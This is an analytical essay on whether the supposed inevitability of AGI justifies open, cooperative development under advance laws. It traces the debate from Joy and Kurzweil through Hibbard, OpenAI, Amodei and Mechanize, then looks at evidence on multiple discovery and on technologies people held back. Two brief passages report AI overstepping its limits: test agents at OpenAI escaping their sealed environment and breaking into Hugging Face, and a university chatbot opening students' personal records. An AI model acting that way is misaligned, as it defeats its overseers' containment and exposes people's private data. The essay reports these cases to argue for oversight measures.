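# Does the inevitability of AGI justify open, cooperative development under laws made in advance?

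## The argument and where it came from

Many people who fear advanced artificial intelligence (AI) still oppose stopping its development. They expect that, whatever any single government or company decides, someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. They therefore think the useful choice is how to build it. They want developers to work openly and cooperatively, under laws that forbid dangerous uses before anyone is harmed. The main parts of this argument go back to a dispute in 2000 about nanotechnology and robots, and executives of leading AI companies now make versions of it.

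Definitions of AGI vary in ways that affect the argument. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defines it as AI that equals or beats a human expert at basically any cognitive task, excluding problems that require physical action. This is a higher standard than doing the work of an ordinary competent person. A less demanding definition makes it safer to predict that somebody will build AGI, but it also makes it harder to write a law against building it, because the prohibited systems would be close to ordinary commercial software. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

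Two dangers come up throughout the debate. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, such as by using it to build a biological weapon. Loss of control is harm from a system acting against the intentions of the people who built or run it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards a developer adds and tests, while the risk of losing control depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well anyone can see what it is doing internally, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

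In December 2026 AI is overtaking people in one field after another. Frontier models work as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and AI companies use them in the research that produces the next models. Progress has sped up sharply since about the summer, as Amodei observed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). That summer, agents being tested at OpenAI escaped the sealed environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI auditor Anna August recounts the episode in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026). AI cannot yet design and build its own successors, generation after generation, without human involvement. Amodei calls this ability full recursive self-improvement and thinks it may be possible soon. Eli Lifland, who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, writes in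 *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work is also still to come. AGI in the sense used here has therefore not arrived.

### The five steps

Laid out in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone will probably build AGI.
2. The real choice is therefore how to build it, not whether.
3. Attempts to suppress the research will fail or backfire.
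4. Cooperation among developers, and transparency about what they do, lower the danger.
5. Governments should put laws against misuse in place before the harm happens.

Suppression means stopping or forbidding work on advanced AI as a safety measure, by law, by treaty or by agreement among researchers. Older writing calls it relinquishment.

The steps depend on one another less than the numbering suggests. The forecast that someone will build AGI is needed only to rule out the option of not building it. If AGI is coming regardless, a country that abstains gives up its influence over the result and prevents nothing. The claim that suppression fails has much the same effect for a different reason. A person can think AGI is avoidable in principle and still expect a ban to collapse, because each country that abstains gives an advantage to those that don't. Either claim would leave how to build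 AGI as the practical question, which may be why writers on the subject switch so easily between them.

People can support the recommendations about openness and law without accepting any of this. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, writes, "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." Karpf still wants regulation, arguing that new technologies follow the money and that regulation changes where the money is, a reason that inevitability would undercut. Lifland goes further and wants AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Lifland would resume only if those talks failed, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. Wanting a halt is compatible with all the transparency that the argument recommends, and Lifland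 also supports mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company).

A government could also accept the forecast and reject openness. If it expected AGI soon and feared what its rivals would do with it, it might build in secret and regulate everyone else. Laws against misuse, taken literally, cover only part of the danger, because they deter people who intend harm. When an AI system does something that nobody intended, there may be no such person to deter. To prevent that harm, the law has to regulate how the developer trains and tests the system.

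### Joy and Kurzweil

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, opened the dispute with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay published in Wired in April 2000. He feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, above all because their products might copy themselves, so a single accident or attack could spread without further human effort. He thought an intelligent robot was possible by 2030. He considered and rejected two ways to escape these dangers. Settling other planets would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow the settlers anyway. A defensive shield of nanotechnology could itself attack the living world, much as an immune system can attack the body. He concluded that the only realistic course was relinquishment, which he described as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

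Joy believed there was still time to change course, though he thought the last chance was approaching fast. His model was the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the conventions of 1972 and 1993 on biological and chemical arms. He acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect, because governments had developed those weapons largely in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for sale, and nobody could cleanly separate the military uses from the commercial ones. Checking that everyone had stopped would require inspection on an unprecedented scale, both online and at physical sites, new protection for trade secrets, and scientists willing to blow the whistle. Joy wrote in Wired that the substantial need was for transparency. He had therefore already reached the fourth step of the argument while arguing the opposite side,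 in what became the best-known call for suppression.

Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied that October in *Promise + Peril*. He shared Joy's fears, had helped inspire them, and often defended Joy against critics who thought such technologies impossible, but he considered Joy's remedy too broad. He argued that nobody could shut down nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because it is the inevitable result of a long trend toward making things smaller, carried forward by many separate projects with different aims. He also thought that giving up such a field would deprive sick people of treatments and be economic suicide for whoever did it. The work would continue underground, beyond the reach of ethics or regulation, and leave deadly expertise to the least responsible people.

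In this exchange, Kurzweil accepted some bans, in the form of "fine-grained" relinquishment. He cited a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists forgo any device able to replicate itself in a natural environment, and a design in which replicating machines must fetch their copying instructions from a secure central server instead of carrying their own. Regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance would handle the remaining risks. As evidence that this could work, he pointed to computer viruses. Defences had evolved in response to them, and the damage was well under a tenth of one percent of the benefit people got from computers and networks. He conceded that computer viruses rarely kill anybody, but replied that society would respond far more intensely to something that did.

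The two men disagreed about how wide a prohibition should be, and that question is harder for AI than for nanotechnology. "No self-replication in the wild" refers to a definite property that an inspector could look for, but the equivalent for AGI is much less clear. The closest current proposal is probably Amodei's suggested limit on recursive self-improvement, which would forbid one way of building more capable AI and leave the rest of the field unrestricted.

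Max More, another of Joy's critics, called relinquishment a utopian fantasy in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), and thought that adding coercive enforcement would turn it into a dystopia.

### Openness joins the argument

Bill Hibbard made openness, which was not among Kurzweil's remedies, central to *Open Source AI*, a 2008 workshop paper from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard had "little doubt" that people would build machines significantly more intelligent than themselves during this century. He noted that neuroscientists keep finding correlations between mental events and physical events in the brain, and reasoned that if physical brains explain minds, technology will eventually produce minds with artificial brains. He argued that existing law and economics would have to change, because under them machines would do every job and their owners would take the proceeds,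 resulting in chaos.

Hibbard's case for transparency draws on the ordinary theory of representation. People who act on behalf of others may serve themselves instead, and the standard protection is to let those they represent see what they are doing. He argued that the designers and funders of superhuman AI act for all of humanity, whether or not they want to, and that the stakes strongly tempt them to cheat. He therefore wanted law and public opinion to recognise them as humanity's agents and require them to publish their designs. He added that open designs let many people search for errors and set a cooperative tone in politics.

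Hibbard also recognized that malicious and incompetent people could use an open design. He answered that benign and competent people would have to outcompete them, with "good guy" AIs policing the bad ones. Eight years later, Hibbard (2016) argued in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the first human-level systems would need computing resources that only a few institutions possess. Secret projects would therefore be hard to hide, and governments under public pressure could find and stop them. This answer is better than the first, but it makes openness safe only where the state can detect and shut down AI projects it disapproves of, which is very close to the power that opponents of suppression say no state could exercise. It also assumes that AI will not improve explosively, and the possibility of recursive self-improvement casts doubt on that assumption.

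Hibbard was by then working with Ben Goertzel, who led the open-source AGI project OpenCog. In a joint appeal, they and their colleagues asked for AI to be something the whole human race does for itself, not something small groups foist on everyone else. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) had already given the fullest early version of the argument that AGI development should be guided because a ban won't work. Goertzel and Pitt imagined an "AGI Sputnik moment", a breakthrough that makes human-level AI look near to the public and to policymakers. They argued that governments would see no reason to restrict profitable software before that moment, and that afterwards the benefits of AGI would be so obvious that at least some countries would keep pursuing it. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had also failed to agree on tests for progress toward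 AGI, and Goertzel and Pitt knew of no rule for separating ordinary AI from early AGI that was clear enough to put into policy. They concluded that, if AGI is feasible at all, how to manage and guide its development is the more practical topic.

That conclusion rests mainly on the difficulty of a ban and very little on any law of technological progress. The two also claimed little for their own remedy. They wrote that their preference for openness was intuitive and that there were good qualitative arguments against it. They were doubtful about law and asked whether regulation would simply drive the work abroad or underground. They accepted the first three steps, leaned toward the fourth and had no great confidence in the fifth.

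The transhumanist group Transpolitica was more hopeful about rules. Its *To AGI or not AGI?* proposes "framework conditions" that would rule out dangerous shortcuts without ruling out AGI, arguing that countries would accept these more readily than a blanket ban. It would also require developers to put as much effort into safety as into capability. But it allows that the world might commit itself never to create AGI, given a compelling enough argument, which implies that a ban would be difficult but not impossible.

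### The argument inside the industry

By 2023 the people making the argument were also building the technology. In May of that year Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's leaders, published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short statement on AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They argued that stopping superintelligence would be risky and hard because its benefits are tremendous, the cost of building it falls every year, the number of builders is growing rapidly, and it is "inherently part of the technological path we are on". Stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, they wrote, and even that might not work, so "we have to get it right".

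The first three reasons are ordinary observations about incentives, which policy might change. The fourth comes close to restating the conclusion. OpenAI's remedies are more specific than anything Hibbard or Goertzel had offered. The leading developers would coordinate, either by merging their work into a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to cap the yearly growth in capability. An international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect every effort above a certain threshold of capability or computing power, require audits, and restrict how developers deploy their systems. Models below the threshold, including open-source ones, would be exempt. OpenAI suggested that tracking computing power and energy use could make such an agency workable. If so, the same tracking would help to enforce a halt, so the inspection its leaders wanted is closer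 to the surveillance they thought impractical than their statement implies.

Amodei's essay of November 2026 is the most prominent recent version of the argument, and a more cautious one. He recalls deciding, when he entered the field, that people could change the size of the risk, and that he therefore had to ask "not just *whether* to build AI" but how. He keeps the first question open, adding that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. All three bear mainly on whether a pause is desirable. For infeasibility, he offers little beyond a remark that a sizable number of actors can now build powerful AI. He instead wants pacing, a slower growth of capabilities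 that lets safety work keep up, and he sketches legislation to achieve it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also complains that Amodei barely argues for his claim that good choices can make the risks very small. He adds that Anthropic's whole strategy depends on this being true. It may still be true, and Mowshowitz grants that safeguards do solve most of the problems with today's systems. But Amodei's defense of the claim is brief given how much depends on it.

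Organisations hire August to check their AI. At one university, August found that a chatbot meant to answer general questions about the calendar had been opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault, but nobody kept an official record because no rule required one. The European Union's AI Act would not have helped, because its duty to report serious incidents covers only high-risk systems, does not take effect until December 2027, and excludes near misses that harm no one. August sees the same gap in the Hugging Face break-in, where teams inside OpenAI had noticed warning signs for weeks before outsiders learned anything.

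August thinks a pause is unlikely because no company or country can risk stopping first. August therefore asks for three measures that don't require anyone to slow down: registration of frontier models before deployment, incident reports on a fixed legal deadline, and independent audits of both the products companies release and the environments where they test their models. The premise is weaker than the word "unstoppable" in the essay's title, since it describes a coordination problem and leaves open whether companies and countries could stop together. Registration and audits would be worth having either way. But they would expose dangerous conduct without forbidding it, so they cover the fourth step of the argument better than the fifth.

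Not everyone accepts even the outline of this argument. Some want development halted. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens pacing to slowing a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon when the driver needs to stop. Others want to build without hindrance and see regulation as the obstacle. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 comes close to this position. AGORA's summary of the plan, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), lists removing regulations among its main aims, alongside model evaluations and biosecurity measures. Still others doubt that AGI is coming at all. The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, in remarks that appear in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, answered Joy that faster chips and machines will not necessarily get any smarter.

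## What "inevitable" can mean, and the evidence for it

When people call AGI inevitable, they can mean that it is possible, that someone will build it eventually, that someone will build it soon, or that someone will build it no matter what anyone chooses. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another. For example, a good forecast of when AGI will arrive doesn't prove that people couldn't stop it.

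Possibility is now the least disputed of the four. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses the word "pessimists" only for people who think AGI is impossible. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn, who object in principle that intelligence may depend on something specific to biology. That objection has little force if AGI is defined only by the work a system can do. Other doubts are practical. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, cites a March 2025 survey in which 76 percent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But they were judging one method, and the models have improved greatly since.

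Whether AGI is coming soon is a separate question from whether anyone could prevent it. Forecasts of an early date normally assume that companies will keep spending and governments will keep letting them. Fast progress makes these forecasts more believable, but it doesn't test that assumption.

Weak inevitability is the claim that people will probably build AGI eventually, but that its date, builder and design depend on people's choices. Strong inevitability is the claim that they will build it at about the same time and in about the same way whatever anyone chooses. People who want to guide AGI instead of stopping it can accept only the weak version, because if nobody can change how developers build AGI, openness, cooperation and early laws can't change it either.

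The most general form of the weak claim is the technological completion conjecture, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture sets no date, so it is consistent with a ban that lasts fifty years and then collapses. Its condition covers research as a whole, so that condition would still be met if governments banned only AI and the rest of science continued. The conjecture would then imply that someone eventually gets around the ban.

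The conjecture does not prove that a ban must fail. A technology that people held back forever while other research continued would be a counterexample, so anyone who assumes the conjecture has already assumed that this won't happen. Fisher and Severini recount that Bostrom made a radical transformation of the human condition depend on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, both of which he thought likely but not certain.

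### The case that the future is already fixed

The boldest recent statement of inevitability comes from Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the entire economy. Its founders previously worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that physical constraints and economic incentives have, to a first approximation, already settled the course of civilization. They think humanity will develop much the same technologies, in much the same order and manner, "regardless of what choices we make now".

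Barnett and his co-founders begin by arguing that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses. Once the prerequisites exist, they argue, invention follows quickly and often in several places at once. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminum. The co-founders infer from Nvidia's revenues that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They also point to similarities between societies that had no contact with each other. Mexico and Europe had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, but when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated farming, cities on rectangular grids, the concept of zero and a tax bureaucracy.

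The economic half of the argument explains why people would develop a technology once it became possible. Barnett and colleagues accept that a country can restrict nuclear power, because coal and gas do nearly the same job. They think restraint fails when a technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no substitute, and full automation is their main example. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer can send a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They therefore expect companies that only assist their workers to lose to companies that replace them.

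This is a larger prediction than AGI because it includes physical work, but it falls short of strong inevitability because it leaves the date open. The founders of Mechanize allow that barriers can delay a technology, and they urge their readers to speed automation up, which would be pointless if the date were fixed. They claim only that the order and the manner are fixed, and their argument about the manner is thin. Even if machines that replace workers always outcompete machines that assist them, that wouldn't determine who controls the machines, what safeguards they have, or whether anyone understands how they work inside. People worried about AGI mostly want to influence those things.

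### What multiple discovery shows

Scholars have been collecting cases of independent discovery for more than a century. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 of them and concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, although nobody can know it in advance. One of their examples, which Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes, is the electric railway. At least six men claimed to have invented it independently, and Ogburn and Thomas suggested that it was inevitable, given railways and electric motors.

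The sociologist Robert Merton stated the conditions more exactly in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. The founders of Mechanize quote Merton on how common multiple discovery is but omit the condition about attention. That condition matters because governments can't easily remove knowledge from the world, but they can affect how many people work on a problem and how much funding those people have.

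A list of simultaneous discoveries also can't show how common they are. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that counted whole populations of ideas. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implied that a researcher had about a 2.5 percent chance of being scooped on any given project. In structural biology, where nearly everyone deposits results in one database, more than one team had worked on 2.9 percent of proteins. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first came to about 0.02 percent of successful applications.

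Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If somebody else has a chance *p* of publishing it each year, the chance that it is still unpublished after twenty years is (1 − *p*)²⁰. That is 67 percent if *p* is 2 percent, and 54 percent if *p* is 3 percent. But important ideas attract far more people. The most popular cluster of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. If *p* is 10 percent for an important idea, the chance drops to 12 percent. Clancy concludes that the main body of human knowledge is robust to such losses, but its finer details are not.

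In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) looked only at famous inventions and found even more duplication. Of about 190 that appeared between 1800 and 1970, 105 had more than one plausible description or attempt, and 72 had more than one success or near-success. Classifying them took a good deal of judgment, particularly about whether efforts were independent. For example, Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both learned to vulcanize rubber, but Hancock apparently started after getting a sample of Goodyear's.

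AGI is an obviously important idea, so these findings give good reason to think that no single inventor is essential to it. They are much weaker evidence about when it will arrive. Julius Lilienfeld patented a design resembling the transistor in 1926, and Bell Labs applied to patent a working one in 1948. In another essay, excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, Potter had the AI model Claude estimate when each of 166 inventions first became feasible. The 60 that appeared after 1900 all came no more than 50 years after they would have been straightforward to invent, and three-quarters of them came within 10 years. These are an AI's guesses, as Potter points out, but they seem reasonable. Ten years is a short time in the history of technology, but it is more than twice as long as the time since OpenAI trained GPT-4.

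Separated groups of researchers do not always converge. After the First World War broke out, the share of scientists' citations that went to work from the enemy side fell by 85 percent, and the subjects of papers on the two sides drifted further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had barely studied. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when a Soviet colleague introduced him to a body of work on it. Clancy adds that it is far from clear that renewed contact transformed mathematics overall. If it did not, that would fit the picture of a robust trunk of discoveries with variable branches.

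All of this evidence concerns what happens when one inventor, or one side, is missing and everyone else carries on. It suggests that a single company could not prevent AGI by choosing not to build it. It can't show what would happen if the leading governments acted together, because these researchers did not study inventions that governments had jointly tried to prevent. Technologies that people have deliberately held back are a better test of that.

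### Money, rivals and copying

The pressures behind AI development are very strong. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of the future spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to by late October. The total covers data centers, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. Commitments on this scale make stopping expensive, but they don't show that the companies had no choice about making them.

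Few organisations are at the frontier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) cites a list of the six most influential developers, all of them American, and an observation that almost every start-up depends on the computing infrastructure of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Hibbard expected this kind of concentration to make secret projects hard to hide.

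The followers are only a few months behind, but how soon they would get there if the leaders stopped depends on how they are keeping up. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington sees distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, as the main reason Chinese developers have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese development told Reuters it was one factor among several. To the extent that the official is right, the lag measures how quickly Chinese companies can learn from American models, and is little evidence of how soon they would have got there alone. The same problem arises with Goodyear and Hancock. If the leaders slowed down, some of their rivals would probably slow down too.

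### Replies to the strong claim

Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, answers the founders of Mechanize point by point. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building AI meant to serve individual users, so both sides have a commercial interest in the argument. He agrees that inventions depend on earlier ones and that different people often discover the same thing at the same time, but he denies that societies with the same means always build the same things. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but not on carts. The Maya built a raised road more than sixty miles long but had no wheeled vehicles. The Incas loaded cargo onto llamas, though the animals could have pulled it.

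Drago thinks that replying that wheels reached the Americas in the end makes the claim unfalsifiable, because no failure to invent something could then count against it. He has the same complaint about the appeal to overwhelming advantage, since promoters can call a technology decisive if people get it early and not important enough if they never develop it. Barnett and the others do offer a criterion that can be applied in advance, which is that the technology must bring a large, quick advantage and have no substitute. But they apply it to human cloning in a way that rather suits their argument, setting cloning aside because its benefits would take decades or centuries to arrive.

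Drago's best example is AI itself. Google chose to publish its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, even though keeping it secret would have been more profitable. Donors who expected no return pledged a billion dollars to start OpenAI. OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. Drago thinks such decisions brought general intelligence decades closer. The research on multiple discovery suggests that "decades" is an overestimate, because someone else would probably have taken similar steps within a few years. Still, a few years is a large difference when people are trying to make a technology safe before it arrives.

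Another part of Drago's reply has become less convincing. He hoped that tools to assist workers could stay ahead of machines that replace them, partly because the autonomous agents of 2025 were so unreliable. Agents have improved greatly since then. He said he couldn't guarantee that his alternative would win, and he thought people would have to develop it quickly, while ordinary workers still had money to spend on it.

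Several people on the forum LessWrong objected that history depends too heavily on particular events and individuals for the future to be fixed. *Human agency at stake* summarizes one such argument, in which influence follows a power law, so that a few moments matter far more than the rest, and the paths of technology diverge. The usual example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. His decision may have prevented a nuclear war, but nuclear weapons still existed afterward, so it is better evidence that people can change what happens with a technology than that they can prevent it from existing. This is enough to refute the idea that choices don't matter, but not to refute weak inevitability.

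Jan Kulveit argues that the founders of Mechanize treat humanity's poor coordination as permanent. He thinks a civilization that became better at acting on its intentions could choose among technologies, and that some people are trying to build the tools needed to do so. Barnett hardly defended the determinism in his reply. He argued that faster AI could save billions of lives through medical advances, and that a pause would not meaningfully lower the chance of AI taking power by violence. Someone who thought AGI entirely avoidable could give the same reasons for wanting it soon.

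Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, think that disputes about AI's long-term future are largely disputes about history. They use "strong" for the view that AI will certainly transform society and "weak" for the view that it probably will. They argue that anyone who holds either view has to assume that non-biological intelligence is achievable, that patterns in the distant past are a guide to the future, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams started from the growth of coal output and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Kurzweil's later curves are more elaborate versions of the same idea. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks that these curves will flatten into S-shapes. But Modis has also been wrong. He predicted that internet use would level off at around 72 percent,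 and in the United States it is now above 90 percent.

Fisher and Severini also doubt that surveys of experts provide an independent check. Bostrom relied on such surveys in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the surveyors had organised, and people who take AGI seriously are more likely to answer questions about it. Fisher and Severini were writing in January 2025, and progress since then has made the question of whether AGI could come soon much less speculative. But no benchmark can measure what would have happened if people had chosen differently, so they are still right that the argument over that question is about history.

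The AI Now Institute focuses more on who gains from the belief. It argues that talk of imminent AGI gives the industry's plans "a veneer of inevitability", keeps investment flowing, and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the harms of existing systems. A claim isn't false just because the people making it benefit from it. The founders of Mechanize, for example, end their essay with a job advertisement but might still be right. AI Now also relied on describing the models as shallow, which was a weak argument in 2025 and is weaker now. But its accusation that governments use inevitability as an excuse can be checked against what politicians have said.

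### The Senate hearings

Rachel Leach studied the six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. She went through about 15 hours of recorded testimony, classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, and sorted statements, mostly about three lines long, into themes. Industry witnesses repeatedly said that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead because they carry American values. Senators took up these beliefs.

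The best evidence that people believe in inevitability is a metaphor they share. William Dally of Nvidia told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker had said at an earlier hearing that there was no way to put it back. Leach quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, as saying of the proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Blumenthal compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Two of the witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the open letter that asked for a pause.

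Leach concludes that a belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to dismiss any legislation that would slow AI or meaningfully shape it. The quotation supports only part of this. Blumenthal was one senator, and he was predicting that a pause would not happen because too many people were chasing the money. He also seems to have been complaining about the lack of rules. In September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley tried to shape the technology by proposing that companies be required to get a licence to develop advanced models. He supported regulation even though he had given up on a pause, which is much what the argument for guiding AGI recommends.

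The study is also limited because Leach doesn't report how often each theme appeared and set out to look for framings that serve the industry. Leach writes that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented technology companies, and at one point counts ten of sixteen as industry representatives, but the paper's appendix lists 21 people and labels only eight of them as purely industry. Leach does notice a real tension in the testimony, since the same industry that calls AI unstoppable also warns that regulation could stop innovation. The two claims can be consistent if the companies mean that somebody will build AGI but that American companies might lose their lead. In that case, though, the companies want to protect their own position in a technology they call inevitable.

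### How the belief can help make itself true

Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. The computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge identified part of this mechanism in 1993, when he expected people to stop at nothing to be first. A company that expects a rival to build AGI sees little to gain from holding back, so it hires and spends, and the rival takes this as proof that they are racing. Investors fund what they expect to succeed. Engineers who would refuse to work on a dangerous project may join if they think it will go ahead without them. Drago thinks Mechanize insists on inevitability to recruit such people, because skilled researchers are so scarce that Meta reportedly offered one a billion dollars and then had to raise the offer to $1.5 billion. Legislators don't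 spend years on a law they expect to fail.

Whether developers build AGI can depend on what they expect each other to do. Suppose two developers would both rather see nobody build AGI than race. Each values mutual restraint at 4, building alone at 3, both building at 2, and holding back while the other builds at 0. If a developer thinks the other will build with probability *q*, holding back is worth 4(1 − *q*) on average and building is worth 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, so holding back is better only if *q* is less than one third. Two developers who trust each other will therefore both hold back, but with the same preferences they will both build if each comes to think the other is more than one-third likely to do so.

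Suppose instead that building alone is worth 5 because the winner takes the whole market. Building is then better at every value of *q*, and reassurance achieves nothing unless somebody also changes the payoffs, for instance with penalties. An observer who saw both developers build could not tell from that alone which set of preferences they had.

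## What the history of restrained technologies shows

In *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argues that people often hold back technologies they could build, and that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Many machines go unbuilt because nobody would want them, and Grace thinks a sufficiently dangerous AI is one of these. If switching it on would probably ruin whoever did so, no economic force favors building it, although somebody might still do it by mistake.

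Grace then lists technologies that do have economic value but have advanced much more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics. They include nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and much of medicine. For example, from the 1970s to the 2000s the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, an infection that was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

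Fracking and nuclear power qualify for this list even though both are large industries, and Grace acknowledges that some of the weapons on it may not be useful. The list is good evidence that people often slow valuable technologies out of caution, but much weaker evidence that they can prevent one. Grace answers that a delay is worth having, and that people who worry about AI tend to treat any obstacle that can't last forever as worthless. Anyone who accepts only weak inevitability should agree, because that view leaves the date open.

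Grace also thinks economic forces are weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, while bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year. But people spent far less money looking for things to invent then, and the companies building AI today have plenty of money and attention.

### Counting what nobody built

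*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, describes more technologies that were delayed or abandoned. Some delays were oversights. People had been weaving for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. Others were misunderstandings, as when the English neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Some technologies were abandoned by decision. Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. Maas later had a working list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed analysis.

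Two of the cases involve AI itself. Early computers suited symbolic programs better than neural networks, which may have set neural networks back by decades. In the early 1990s, the Pentagon's research agency cancelled a ten-year effort to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. Neither was a safety measure, and the field has since more than recovered from both.

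Maas thinks any list of restrained technologies is missing cases. Weapons that were built and treaties that failed are easy to remember, while a proposal that nobody pursued becomes a footnote or leaves no public record. Historians may also misread the cases they do find. When a government gives up a technology because of its risks, people later tend to assume the technology would never have worked.

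These points are reasonable, but the list can't show how often restraint succeeds. Its cases were chosen because they fit, as in the lists of simultaneous discoveries. Motives are also hard to establish. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found gasoline cars more masculine and better for touring, but poor batteries would explain it at least as well. Individual cases are more useful than the total number, as long as nobody expects them to repeat exactly. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) suggests reading the history of the atomic bomb as another traveller's account of a journey through a nearby land, rather than as a map.

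### Fission, 1939–40

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing their results on nuclear fission, but not to stop the research. He feared that a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others, would give Germany a bomb.

*Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, describes a plan to keep nuclear research secret. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, at first answered "Nuts!", but in March 1939 he gave way to a majority of his colleagues and asked the Physical Review to hold Columbia's papers. Leading British physicists and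 a rival laboratory in Washington agreed to cooperate. Niels Bohr, who would later plead for openness about nuclear weapons, also agreed, though he doubted that secrecy would work.

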